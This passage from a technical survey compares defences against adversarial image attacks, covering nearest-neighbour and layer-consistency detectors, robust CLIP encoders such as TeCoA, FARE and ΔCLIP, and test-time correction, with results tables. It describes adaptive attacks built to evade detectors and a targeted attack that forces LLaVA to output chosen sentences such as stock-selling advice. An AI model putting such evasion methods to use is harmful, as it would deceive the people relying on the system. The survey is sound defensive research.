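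Suppose an attacked image of a cat has four cats and one dog as neighbours in the first layer, three cats and two dogs in the second, and five dogs in the third. The seven cats count against "dog", and only one calibration value is 7 or higher, so the support for "dog" is 0.1. The eight dogs count against "cat", and no calibration value is 8 or higher, so the support for "cat" is 0. DkNN would therefore predict "dog", with a credibility of 0.1. If one of the two dogs in the second layer had been a cat, DkNN would have predicted the correct label, "cat", despite the attack.

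The calibration set also lets a defender limit false alarms. If new clean inputs come from the same distribution, at most about 5% of them should have a credibility of 0.05 or less, so rejecting any input with credibility that low would keep the false positive rate near 5%.

DkNN needs no adversarial examples, but it stores the output of each layer for the whole training set. The first layers in these experiments had tens of thousands of activations each. To speed up the search for neighbours, Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar vectors so that only a few need comparing.

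DkNN was tested on handwritten digits, house numbers and German traffic signs, using small convolutional networks. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The table gives accuracy on attacked images for the network alone and with DkNN.

| Attack | Digits | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| BIM | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
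| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

Images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes minimal changes, had relatively few neighbours from the wrong class. BIM changes an image as much as its limit allows, and Papernot and McDaniel suspect that its images take on some features of the wrong class. The case for detection by disagreement is therefore strongest for attacks that barely cross the decision boundary. For the other attacks, DkNN depends on low credibility, and most of the adversarial traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5. The network's confidence in the wrong class was often above 0.9 for FGSM and BIM.

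Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, which changes an image until its first-layer embedding resembles that of an image from another class. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 19.6% of the digits with a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of the house numbers with a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255). They argue that many of the resulting images are ambiguous or actually show the wrong digit. The argument is fair for such large budgets, but it relies on inspecting examples, and 70% is a high success rate for an attack on one layer.

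### Training images that support the label

A training image close to the input may have had little effect on the network's answer. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, measure that effect directly and compare it with the image's distance from the input.

An influence function estimates how the loss on a new image x would change if training had given slightly more weight to one training image z. The extra weight would shift the network's weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on x gives

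I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A negative value means that z helps the network reach its answer on x, and a positive value means that z counts against it.

Cohen and colleagues found that the most helpful training images for a clean input are usually also among its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. For an adversarial input, they tend not to be. Their detector finds the most helpful and most harmful training images, and records how far each is from the input and where it ranks among the input's neighbours. A logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images then uses these numbers to classify the input.

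On CIFAR-10, with a 34-layer ResNet, the influence detector's AUROC was 0.993 for DeepFool, 0.995 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.983 for PGD. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.975, 0.965 and 0.947 in the same tests. On CIFAR-100, the influence detector's AUROC for DeepFool was lower, at 0.772. Most of its performance came from one feature, the distance to the helpful images. When the researchers used only the last hidden layer, that feature alone had an AUROC of 0.998 for DeepFool on CIFAR-10. The detector is thus closer to a distance score than one would expect from its design, although it measures distance to a better-chosen set of images.

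It is also very slow, because each new input requires an influence calculation for every training image. Cohen and colleagues tested it with only 10,000 of their 49,000 training images, and they say that real-time use would need a much faster method. In their own adaptive test, detection accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%. But this was a weak test, because their attack kept the altered image close to the training images that supported the original label. An attacker who wants the label "dog" would do better to move the image towards those that support "dog".

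In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues keep the neighbour search but use a trained network instead of a fixed rule to interpret the results. Their detector stores the last-layer embeddings of a set of reference images (5,000 for CIFAR-10) and of an adversarial version of each. For a new input, it retrieves the five nearest embeddings and then their nearest neighbours. These become the nodes of a graph with the input at its centre.

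The detector connects the input to every other node. For two other nodes i and j at distance d(i, j), it computes

A(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t·d(i, j) + θ)),

and draws an edge if the result is above a threshold. Training sets the constants t and θ. A graph attention network, which updates each node with a weighted mixture of the nodes connected to it, then classifies the whole graph as clean or adversarial. Building and classifying a graph took about 1.5 seconds per image.

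The table gives AUROC values for several detectors that Abusnaina and colleagues compared on a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. LID and the graph detector were trained on the attack being tested, except in the last column, where the graph detector was trained only on Carlini-Wagner attacks.

| Attack | DkNN | LID | Graph | Graph, trained on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.615 | 0.736 | 0.999 | 0.985 |
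| PGD | 0.512 | 0.680 | 0.914 | 0.631 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.615 | 0.556 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| AutoAttack | 0.521 | 0.563 | 0.840 | 0.585 |

The graph detector is clearly the best of these when it has been trained on the attack, but it loses much of its advantage on PGD and AutoAttack when it has not. Abusnaina and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that pushes the input away from the adversarial examples in the detector's graph. Against this attack, the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.844, compared with 0.897 against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet the AUROC did not fall, but this may only be because the attacker lacked the detector's parameters and so aimed the attack badly.

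DkNN did little better than guessing on PGD and AutoAttack in this comparison, but Cohen and colleagues report AUROC values between 0.85 and 0.97 for it on CIFAR-10. Both groups trained a detector on its scores. Abusnaina and colleagues took the scores from every block of the network, whereas Cohen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer because including all the layers gave very poor results. The networks and attack settings also differed. Still, if earlier layers reliably kept evidence of the true class, adding them should have helped. Counting neighbours' labels may be a poor way to extract that evidence from a deep network.

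### Checks between layers

Another approach compares the layers with one another. In *NIC*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) look for invariants, which are patterns that hold in the hidden layers on clean inputs and that attacks tend to break. Value invariants describe the activations that clean inputs normally produce in one layer, and provenance invariants describe how those activations normally relate to the ones in the next layer.

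Layers differ in size and are hard to compare directly, so NIC (network invariant checking) attaches a small classifier to each hidden layer to predict the class from that layer alone. On a clean image of a cat, these predictions might go from "cat or dog" at one layer to "cat" at the next, but a sudden jump from "cat" to "dog" would be unusual. NIC learns what is normal with one-class classifiers, which train on examples of a single group, in this case clean inputs. The defender has to train and store these extra models for the inspected layers and run them on every input.

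Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, argue more specifically that an attack disturbs a network mostly in a few large jumps between layers. They measured how much the difference between a clean image and its attacked version grew from each layer to the next. They did the same for harmless changes, such as cropping, flipping and random noise, and set a limit for each layer at three standard deviations above the average. Over 12 combinations of network and dataset, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more layers, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total growth caused by an attack.

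A detector cannot measure this growth because it does not have the clean original. Yun and colleagues instead train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from the last embedding. If an attack moves the last embedding among those of dogs while an earlier layer still has activations typical of a cat, the reconstruction will resemble a dog's activations and will not match the layer's actual ones.

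Some algebra supports this. Let z be the clean activations of a layer and R their reconstruction, with an error of at most e, and let z′ and R′ be the same quantities after the attack. Yun and colleagues prove that the error must rise if

‖z′ − z‖ > 2e + ‖R′ − R‖,

that is, if the activations move further than the reconstruction by more than 2e. The same reasoning works with the two movements exchanged, which covers the example of the cat. The proof does not establish that attacks meet either condition.

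The detector combines the reconstruction errors of n layers into a score called Recovery Testing:

RT = (ln n − E) × ln(average error).

E is the entropy of the errors after they are converted to proportions, and it measures how evenly they are spread across the layers. If four layers have equal errors, E is ln 4 and the first factor is 0. If one of the four accounts for nearly all the error, E is close to 0 and the first factor is about 1.39. The score is therefore meant to pick out errors that are large and concentrated in a few layers.

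A second score, Logit-layer Testing, covers the output, which has no later layer to reconstruct it from. It applies a few slight transformations to the image, fitted on clean data so that they disturb the hidden layers without changing the answer. The score is high if the output changes a lot relative to the hidden layers. To combine the two scores, the detector converts each to a number of standard deviations, based on its rank among clean images, and adds the squares. An image two standard deviations from the median on one score and at the median on the other gets a combined score of 2² + 0² = 4.

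For a 110-layer ResNet, the detector adds 2.59 million parameters, about one and a half times as many as the classifier has. It stores no reference images and requires no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Yun and colleagues measured these detection rates:

| Attack | At 5% false positives | At 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.8% | 94.1% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 99.7% |
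| Carlini-Wagner | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| AutoAttack | 88.9% | 89.9% |

The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.9999 for AutoAttack on the same network and dataset. This figure and the detection rates cannot come from the same experiment. The detector still missed 6% of AutoAttack images at a 50% false positive rate, which, combined with the other rates, limits the AUROC to about 0.96. The detection rates are the more cautious estimate of the detector's performance.

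The false positive rate also rose on unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set for a 5% rate, the detector flagged 35% of non-adversarial images with added Gaussian noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold on similarly altered images brought the rate back to about 5%.

Yun and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on their detector. They measured the share of correctly classified images on which the attacker failed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. With a 5% false positive rate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, this share was 33.7% against Orthogonal-PGD, an attack that separates the two goals so that progress on one does not undo the other. It fell to between 20.7% and 23.4% when the attack combined both goals in a single loss. The share tended to fall as they put more weight on evading the detector, but they tried only three weights, so a larger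 one might have lowered it further.

The detector does make attacks somewhat harder. On images that already fooled the classifier, the direction that lowered the Recovery Testing score nearly always opposed the direction that raised the classifier's loss. The detector was also more useful when combined with a classifier trained to resist attacks. One such classifier had a robust accuracy of 55.9% alone, and the combination correctly labelled or flagged 83.1% of adaptive attacks.

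### The path through the whole network

NIC compares successive layers, but a disturbance may be spread over many connections. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) also suggest that NIC's extra classifiers may add redundancy that hinders detection. Their system instead records a single graph of the network's activity for each input.

The nodes are channels in convolutional layers and single units in fully connected layers. The graph includes only those with activations above a threshold. Each node has summary statistics, such as the average activation and the share of zeros, and the edges have values derived from the network's weights. A graph neural network, trained on clean and adversarial examples, then classifies the graph. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a graph had about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges and took up 5.3 megabytes.

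Ben Hmida and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of six attacks on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught 91.0% of FGSM examples, 90.5% of PGD examples and between 89.0% and 99.0% of examples from the other four attacks. These estimates are rough because each test used only 200 clean images, so a 1% false positive rate means two false alarms. The perturbation budget was as high as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than nine times the usual 8/255. Attacks that large should leave a clearer trace in the network, so the results may not hold for smaller ones.

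When trained only on attacks that use the classifier's weights, the detector also caught between 93% and 100% of attacks that do not, again at a 1% false positive rate. Training on the second kind and testing on the first gave similar results. The detection rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that these test sets were even smaller.

The running time is uncertain because the paper estimates 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in one place and reports measurements of 16 to 21 seconds in another. Ben Hmida and colleagues recommend the system for offline auditing and investigating incidents, which fits the slower figures. They did not test the detector against an attacker who tries to evade it, and they call such a test a crucial next step.

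## The case for training embeddings that attacks cannot move far

Detectors look for signs that an attack has already moved the embedding. If no small change to an input could move its embedding far, most attacks would fail and there would be much less to detect.

With a linear head, we can calculate how far an embedding can move without changing the predicted class. Suppose the correct class leads another class by a margin m, and w is the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. An attack that moves the embedding by a vector v changes the lead by w·v, which is at most ‖w‖‖v‖ in size. The correct class therefore stays ahead of the other class if the movement is shorter than m/‖w‖. If m is 6 and ‖w‖ is 2, the correct class stays ahead as long as the embedding moves less than 3 in any direction.

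### Adversarial training

The usual way to make a network resist attacks is to train it on them, as Mądry and colleagues did. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write the goal as

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

averaged over the training images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change δ within the budget that raises the loss L most. The outer minimum is the defender's, which is to find network weights θ that keep even this worst-case loss low.

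For each batch of images, adversarial training uses a few steps of PGD to find approximate worst-case changes, then updates the network's weights to classify the changed images correctly. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of normal training.

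This loss depends only on the label, so the embedding can still move a long way in directions that don't affect the head's output. That doesn't harm this classifier, but it could harm another model that uses the same embedding. Several methods therefore apply the loss to the embedding itself.

### Metric and contrastive variants

Metric learning trains an encoder so that distances between embeddings reflect similarity. Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, combined it with adversarial training by means of a triplet loss. A triplet consists of an anchor image a, a positive image p of the same class and a negative image n of another class. The loss is

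max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is now a margin that the designer chooses.

Suppose the anchor is an attacked photograph of a cat, at distance 3 from a clean photograph of a cat and 2 from a clean photograph of a dog. With a margin of 1, the loss is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If training brings the attacked image to distance 1 from the cat and 4 from the dog, the sum is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, so the loss is 0 and this triplet no longer affects the weights.

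Mao and colleagues apply the loss to the layer before the output, alongside the usual classification loss, and make at least one image in each triplet adversarial. To save time, they attack only one image per triplet and run PGD on the classification loss. The network therefore doesn't train against the changes that would move its embeddings most. A survey, *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022), reports that the method makes networks more robust to some attacks.

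The triplet loss is harder to attack directly because an image's loss depends on the other images in its triplet. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) handles this by perturbing one member of a pair or triplet at a time to raise the loss.

Contrastive learning needs no class labels. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the encoder to place them close together and far from other images. An adversarial version can use PGD to find a further alteration that pushes the copies apart. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trace such methods back to 2020. They wanted robustness that carries over to new tasks without further training, which requires an encoder that other models already use.

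### CLIP and TeCoA

That encoder is CLIP, which has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ that share one embedding space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs so that matching images and texts have a high cosine similarity. To classify a photograph, CLIP embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a cat" for every class and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for the new classes.

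CLIP's image encoder is also a component of larger vision-language models. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, pass its embeddings to a language model that describes images or answers questions about them. Replacing this one encoder with a robust version could protect all of these systems.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) was an early attempt, introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao and colleagues, 2022). It keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder to match each attacked image z with the text of its correct class y. If s_k is the cosine similarity between φ(z) and the text for class k, the loss is

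−ln( exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k) ).

Training on ImageNet lowers this loss for values of z that PGD finds to raise it. Average robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 other datasets rose by more than 31 percentage points.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with TeCoA. Its training loss uses only the text embeddings of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the embeddings of images outside those classes. The loss also depends only on cosine similarity, which ignores length. Doubling an embedding's length would leave the loss unchanged, but LLaVA uses the embedding without normalizing it, so its answers might get worse.

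### FARE

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which uses neither labels nor text. It starts with a copy of CLIP's image encoder and trains it to lower

L_FARE(x) = max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖²,

where φ_Org is the original encoder, which stays fixed. The new encoder has to give every attacked version of an image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image.

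This also explains why a FARE encoder can replace the original without retraining the rest of LLaVA. The clean image x is one of the allowed choices of z, so the distance between the new and old embeddings of x can't exceed the square root of the loss. If the worst-case loss is 0.25, the new embeddings of the clean image and of every attacked version lie within 0.5 of the original embedding. LLaVA's other components therefore receive nearly the same inputs they were tuned for.

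Zero-shot classification uses cosine similarity, so Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small change in the embedding changes the cosine only slightly. For any text embedding, the change is at most

2‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖ / ‖φ_Org(x)‖.

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, each cosine changes by at most 0.1, so a class that led by more than 0.2 would keep its lead. The same algebra applies to an attacked image if we replace φ(x) with φ(z). Training lowers the loss only on the training images and against the attacks that PGD finds, so it doesn't guarantee a low loss on new images.

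FARE training took two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, which used about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. The finished encoder runs at the same speed as the original, whereas methods that correct the embedding at test time require extra computation for each input.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE encoders with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 and tested them with two 100-step attacks from AutoAttack. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet and the average across 13 other datasets.

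| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on, but FARE kept more of CLIP's clean accuracy on average across the other datasets. The drop varied widely between datasets. With a training budget of 4/255, FARE's clean accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, which contains images of everyday objects, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, which contains satellite images.

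FARE's small lead in the last column also depends on one dataset, PCAM, which contains tissue images in two classes. FARE scored about 50% on it with or without an attack. A classifier that always gave the same answer would do equally well, and no attack could lower its score. Without PCAM, the two encoders trained at 4/255 tie at about 31%.

FARE's advantage over TeCoA is clearer inside LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption with captions written by people and can exceed 100. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, LLaVA with the original encoder scored 115.5 on clean images but only 3.1 under attack at 4/255. With the FARE encoder trained at that attack strength, it scored 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 under attack, compared with 88.3 and 35.3 for TeCoA.

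They also tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. All 150 attempts at 4/255 succeeded with the original encoder, but none did with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, even though each attack ran for 10,000 steps. On clean images, however, LLaVA with the FARE encoder more often reported objects that were not there, and its score on POPE, a test of such errors, fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

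### Successors to TeCoA and FARE

FARE's balance between clean and robust accuracy looks less favourable at smaller budgets. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, retrained several methods on a smaller CLIP encoder with a budget of 1/255. They measured average accuracy on 14 datasets, attacking with the same budget:

| Encoder | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
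| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

PMG-AFT extends TeCoA with a penalty for outputs that drift from the original CLIP's. TGA-ZSR uses the class text to identify the important parts of an image, and trains the encoder to attend to the same parts under attack. TGA-ZSR had the second-best result against PGD but almost no correct answers against AutoAttack, so the PGD test greatly overestimated its robustness.

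AdvFLYP, the method of Xing and colleagues, uses the kind of data and loss that CLIP was originally trained with. It trains on a million web images with their captions. PGD perturbs a whole batch of images together to make them match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to restore the right matches. This training alone gave 54.3% clean accuracy and 34.9% under AutoAttack. A penalty on how far embeddings move raised clean accuracy to 57.5% but hardly affected robustness. A penalty on changes in how well images match the captions raised robust accuracy to 37.4% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. The results in the table use both penalties.

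Larger budgets cause a different problem for FARE. Its loss limits how far clean embeddings can drift, but the limit is loose if the loss stays high. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found that clean accuracy dropped sharply early in training, especially with budgets of 8/255 and 10/255. Adding a fixed penalty for drift helped clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness.

LORE instead sets a limit for each image:

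‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖φ_Org(x)‖².

A small extra network learns how heavily to penalise each image's drift. The penalty rises when an image exceeds its limit and can fall when the image is within it, which leaves the encoder freer to improve robustness. The designer controls the balance through ρ. In the experiments, LORE had higher robust accuracy than the fixed penalty at similar clean accuracy, and training stayed stable even at 10/255.

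Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that the limit keeps every cosine similarity within 2√ρ of its original value. With ρ = 0.1, which they used in the stability test, the bound allows a change of up to 0.63. This is too large to guarantee that many labels stay the same, so the case for LORE depends on its experimental results.

### Training on attacks from the start

Later methods that adjust CLIP in this way have made modest gains inside LLaVA. At 8/255, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports improving on FARE by 1.8 CIDEr points for captions and 1.4 percentage points for questions about images. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) think such methods have little room left to improve because they have to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings.

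The alternative is to include attacks in the original training. Wang and colleagues did this with ΔCLIP, which they trained on a billion images from the web. They first trained a text encoder on clean data and froze it, then trained the image encoder to match attacked images with their captions. To save computation, most of the training used small images and two PGD steps. Later stages used larger images and up to four steps, and the last stage raised the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255.

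The table shows zero-shot accuracy on clean images and under attack at 4/255. The TeCoA and FARE encoders had also trained at 4/255.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% → 0% | 74.9% → 42.5% | 70.8% → 35.4% | 74.8% → 60.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% → 0% | 37.8% → 8.5% | 63.8% → 12.7% | 91.7% → 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% → 0% | 78.4% → 29.7% | 76.3% → 27.2% | 95.1% → 68.0% |
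| EuroSAT | 61.4% → 0% | 22.5% → 6.5% | 18.2% → 11.1% | 37.8% → 5.0% |

These are among the strongest results of 2025 and 2026, and they counter much of the objection that robustness must reduce clean accuracy. The exception is satellite images, where ΔCLIP lost a lot of clean accuracy and was less robust than FARE. ΔCLIP is also a larger model that takes larger images, so we can't credit its whole lead to the training method.

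To achieve this improvement, ΔCLIP processed about 5.8 billion training samples, more than 2,000 times as many as FARE, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Many systems can use the same encoder once it is trained, but few research groups could afford to repeat the experiment.

Malik and colleagues controlled for encoder size by giving LLaVA an encoder with the same design as CLIP's that other researchers had trained on attacked web images. They trained LLaVA to use this encoder, then attacked the model at 8/255 with a sequence of attacks that required increasing amounts of computation. The average caption score under attack was 41.6 with this encoder and 13.0 with FARE. On clean images, the scores were 96.1 with this encoder, 87.6 with FARE and 100.3 with the original CLIP.

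It isn't clear whether staying close to CLIP held FARE back, since the other encoder also trained on far more varied data. An encoder trained on attacks using ImageNet alone, with no requirement to stay close to CLIP, scored only 7.3 under the same attack, so dropping the requirement is not enough by itself. Training FARE on the other encoder's web images would help separate the two explanations.

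The same study supports focusing on the encoder. When Malik and colleagues kept the original CLIP encoder and trained the rest of LLaVA on attacks, the model's caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its score under attack was zero. When they started from the robust encoder, the same training raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5. Attacks also moved embeddings less in the robust system, where the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked versions of an image was about 0.95, compared with 0.53 with the original encoder.

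### Unfamiliar perturbations

A network that resists changes of the size it trained on may fail against larger ones. The TeCoA encoder that Xing and colleagues trained at 1/255 was 32.2% accurate under AutoAttack at that budget, 16.6% at 2/255 and 2.5% at 4/255. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that FARE, trained at 4/255, blocked all the targeted attacks on LLaVA at that budget, but that 65% succeeded at 16/255.

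One reply is to train with a larger budget. When Wang and colleagues trained both ΔCLIP and LLaVA on attacks of up to 8/255, only 3.3% of the targeted attacks at 16/255 succeeded. But the caption score on clean COCO images was 108.6, lower than the 116.6 when they trained LLaVA at 4/255. Starting with a large budget can also make training less effective, so *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), which adapts FARE to recognising locations, raises the budget gradually.

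Training with a larger L∞ budget may not protect a network against other kinds of changes, such as large changes to a few pixels. Training on every kind of change is impractical, which is one reason to combine robust training with a detector.

### Training for detection

Some training methods are designed to make attacks easier to detect. Reverse cross-entropy, for example, encourages a network to spread probability evenly across the wrong classes. If a ten-class network is 91% confident in "cat", each of the other nine classes should get 1%. Clean cat images then occupy a narrower region of the embedding space, so a density test is more likely to detect an attacked image outside it.

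Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, doubted that attacked images would stay outside such regions. They attacked images of handwritten digits by pulling their embeddings towards the centre of a wrong class, and the attacked embeddings formed clusters that overlapped the clean ones. Some overlap was expected because the attack was designed to move embeddings there, but a detector based on distance can't separate attacked images from clean ones where their embeddings overlap.

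One solution is to give attacked images their own cluster. The encoder has a fixed centre for each class and one more, at the origin, for attacks. An input gets the label of the nearest class centre, and the detector flags it if it is too far from that centre. The distance threshold allows 1% false positives.

During training, PGD repeatedly perturbs images to move their embeddings towards the wrong class centres. The encoder learns to send attacked images that get close enough to pass the detector to the attack cluster, and to return the others to their correct classes. This combines detection with ordinary adversarial training.

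Joe and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew about the detector. The table shows the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector. For comparison, it includes the same method without the attack cluster and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which rejected inputs when its confidence was low. Training used an L∞ budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 8/255.

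| Type of change and budget | With attack cluster | Without attack cluster | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 61% | 89% | 80% |
| L2, 1.0 | 48% | 60% | 67% |
| L1 (sum of all changes), 50 | 72% | 94% | 98% |
| L0, 20 pixels | 53% | 60% | 53% |

The attack cluster helped most against changes the network had not trained on, although the L1 attack still succeeded 72% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs was 84%, slightly below the 87% of Mądry and colleagues' network.

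The advantage also depends on the strict threshold. When Joe and colleagues averaged the AUROC across the classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues was the better detector, with 0.89 against 0.69 at the training budget and 0.64 against 0.42 at double the budget. The attack cluster still helped by this measure, since the same method without it scored only 0.56 at the training budget and 0.16 at double the budget.

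## The case for correcting a disturbed embedding at test time

Rejecting an attacked input is not always safe. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that comes to an altered stop sign. If the car detects the attack and ignores the sign, it doesn't stop. If it stops for every sign it flags, it may brake in moving traffic because someone altered a speed limit sign. So the car needs to know what the sign originally showed.

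Robust training can produce the right answer on adversarial inputs, but it changes the encoder for every input and often lowers accuracy on clean ones. Test-time correction instead leaves the trained weights alone and undoes the attack's effect on each input. Most clean images can pass through almost unchanged. A false alarm also does less harm than it would with a detector, since the system adjusts the image and still gives an answer. However, correction requires extra computation for each input.

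One simple correction is to attack the adversarial image again. Morimoto and colleagues alter the image to lower the network's confidence in its current label until the label changes. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just past the class boundary, so another small change often returns the image to its original class. Restoring the original label is harder when the attack has moved the image far past the boundary or towards an unlikely class. Other methods use the embedding to choose the direction of the correction.

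### Denoising inside the network

Xie and colleagues, who saw attacks cause activity in irrelevant regions of a network's hidden layers, added blocks that smooth this activity out. For position i in a layer, with activation xᵢ, a block computes a weighted average over all positions:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ.

The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for positions with similar activations. For example, an attack might raise one activation to 3. If the block gives that activation a weight of 0.4, and gives two similar positions with activations of 1 a weight of 0.3 each, the average is 1.8. The block passes the averages through a small trained layer and adds the result to the original activations, so that useful detail can survive the smoothing.

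This method only partly avoids changing the weights, because the network and its blocks need adversarial training. On ImageNet, the network classified 55.7% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack at 16/255 and 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack. Its accuracy on clean images was about 65%, compared with about 79% for a normally trained network of the same size. The blocks are ordinary layers that add little to the running time, and the attacks computed gradients through them.

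### Restoring a self-supervised loss

Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, correct the input instead. They use a contrastive loss, like the one that trains SimCLR. An attack on the label tends to raise this loss too. The defender then looks for a small change r that brings it back down:

min_r L_s(x + r), with ‖r‖ no larger than a chosen limit.

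Here L_s is the contrastive loss, which the defender can calculate without knowing the correct label. The search works like PGD in reverse. Each step runs several copies of the image forwards and backwards through the network, so the search is much slower than ordinary classification.

Mao and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the correction. Such an attacker has to raise the classification loss while keeping the contrastive loss low, and Mao and colleagues argue that these goals conflict. They report that the defence still helped against these attackers. However, Morimoto and colleagues describe a notable drop in accuracy on clean images.

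### Test-time counterattacks on CLIP

CLIP's embeddings can guide a correction without a separate loss or robust training. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that a little random noise moved the embeddings of PGD images less than those of clean images. They call this false stability. USAD's stability measure is based on the opposite expectation, that noise disturbs adversarial embeddings more than clean ones.

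Their method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), first adds random noise n to the image and measures

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where f is CLIP's image encoder. If the embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 3, τ is 0.3. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so TTC treats the image as clean and makes no further change. If the noise moves it by only 1.5, τ is 0.15 and the counterattack begins. It uses PGD to find a change δ of up to 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started:

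max_δ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.

By default, TTC takes two steps and averages the initial noise with the results of both steps, using weights of about 2%, 12% and 87% respectively.

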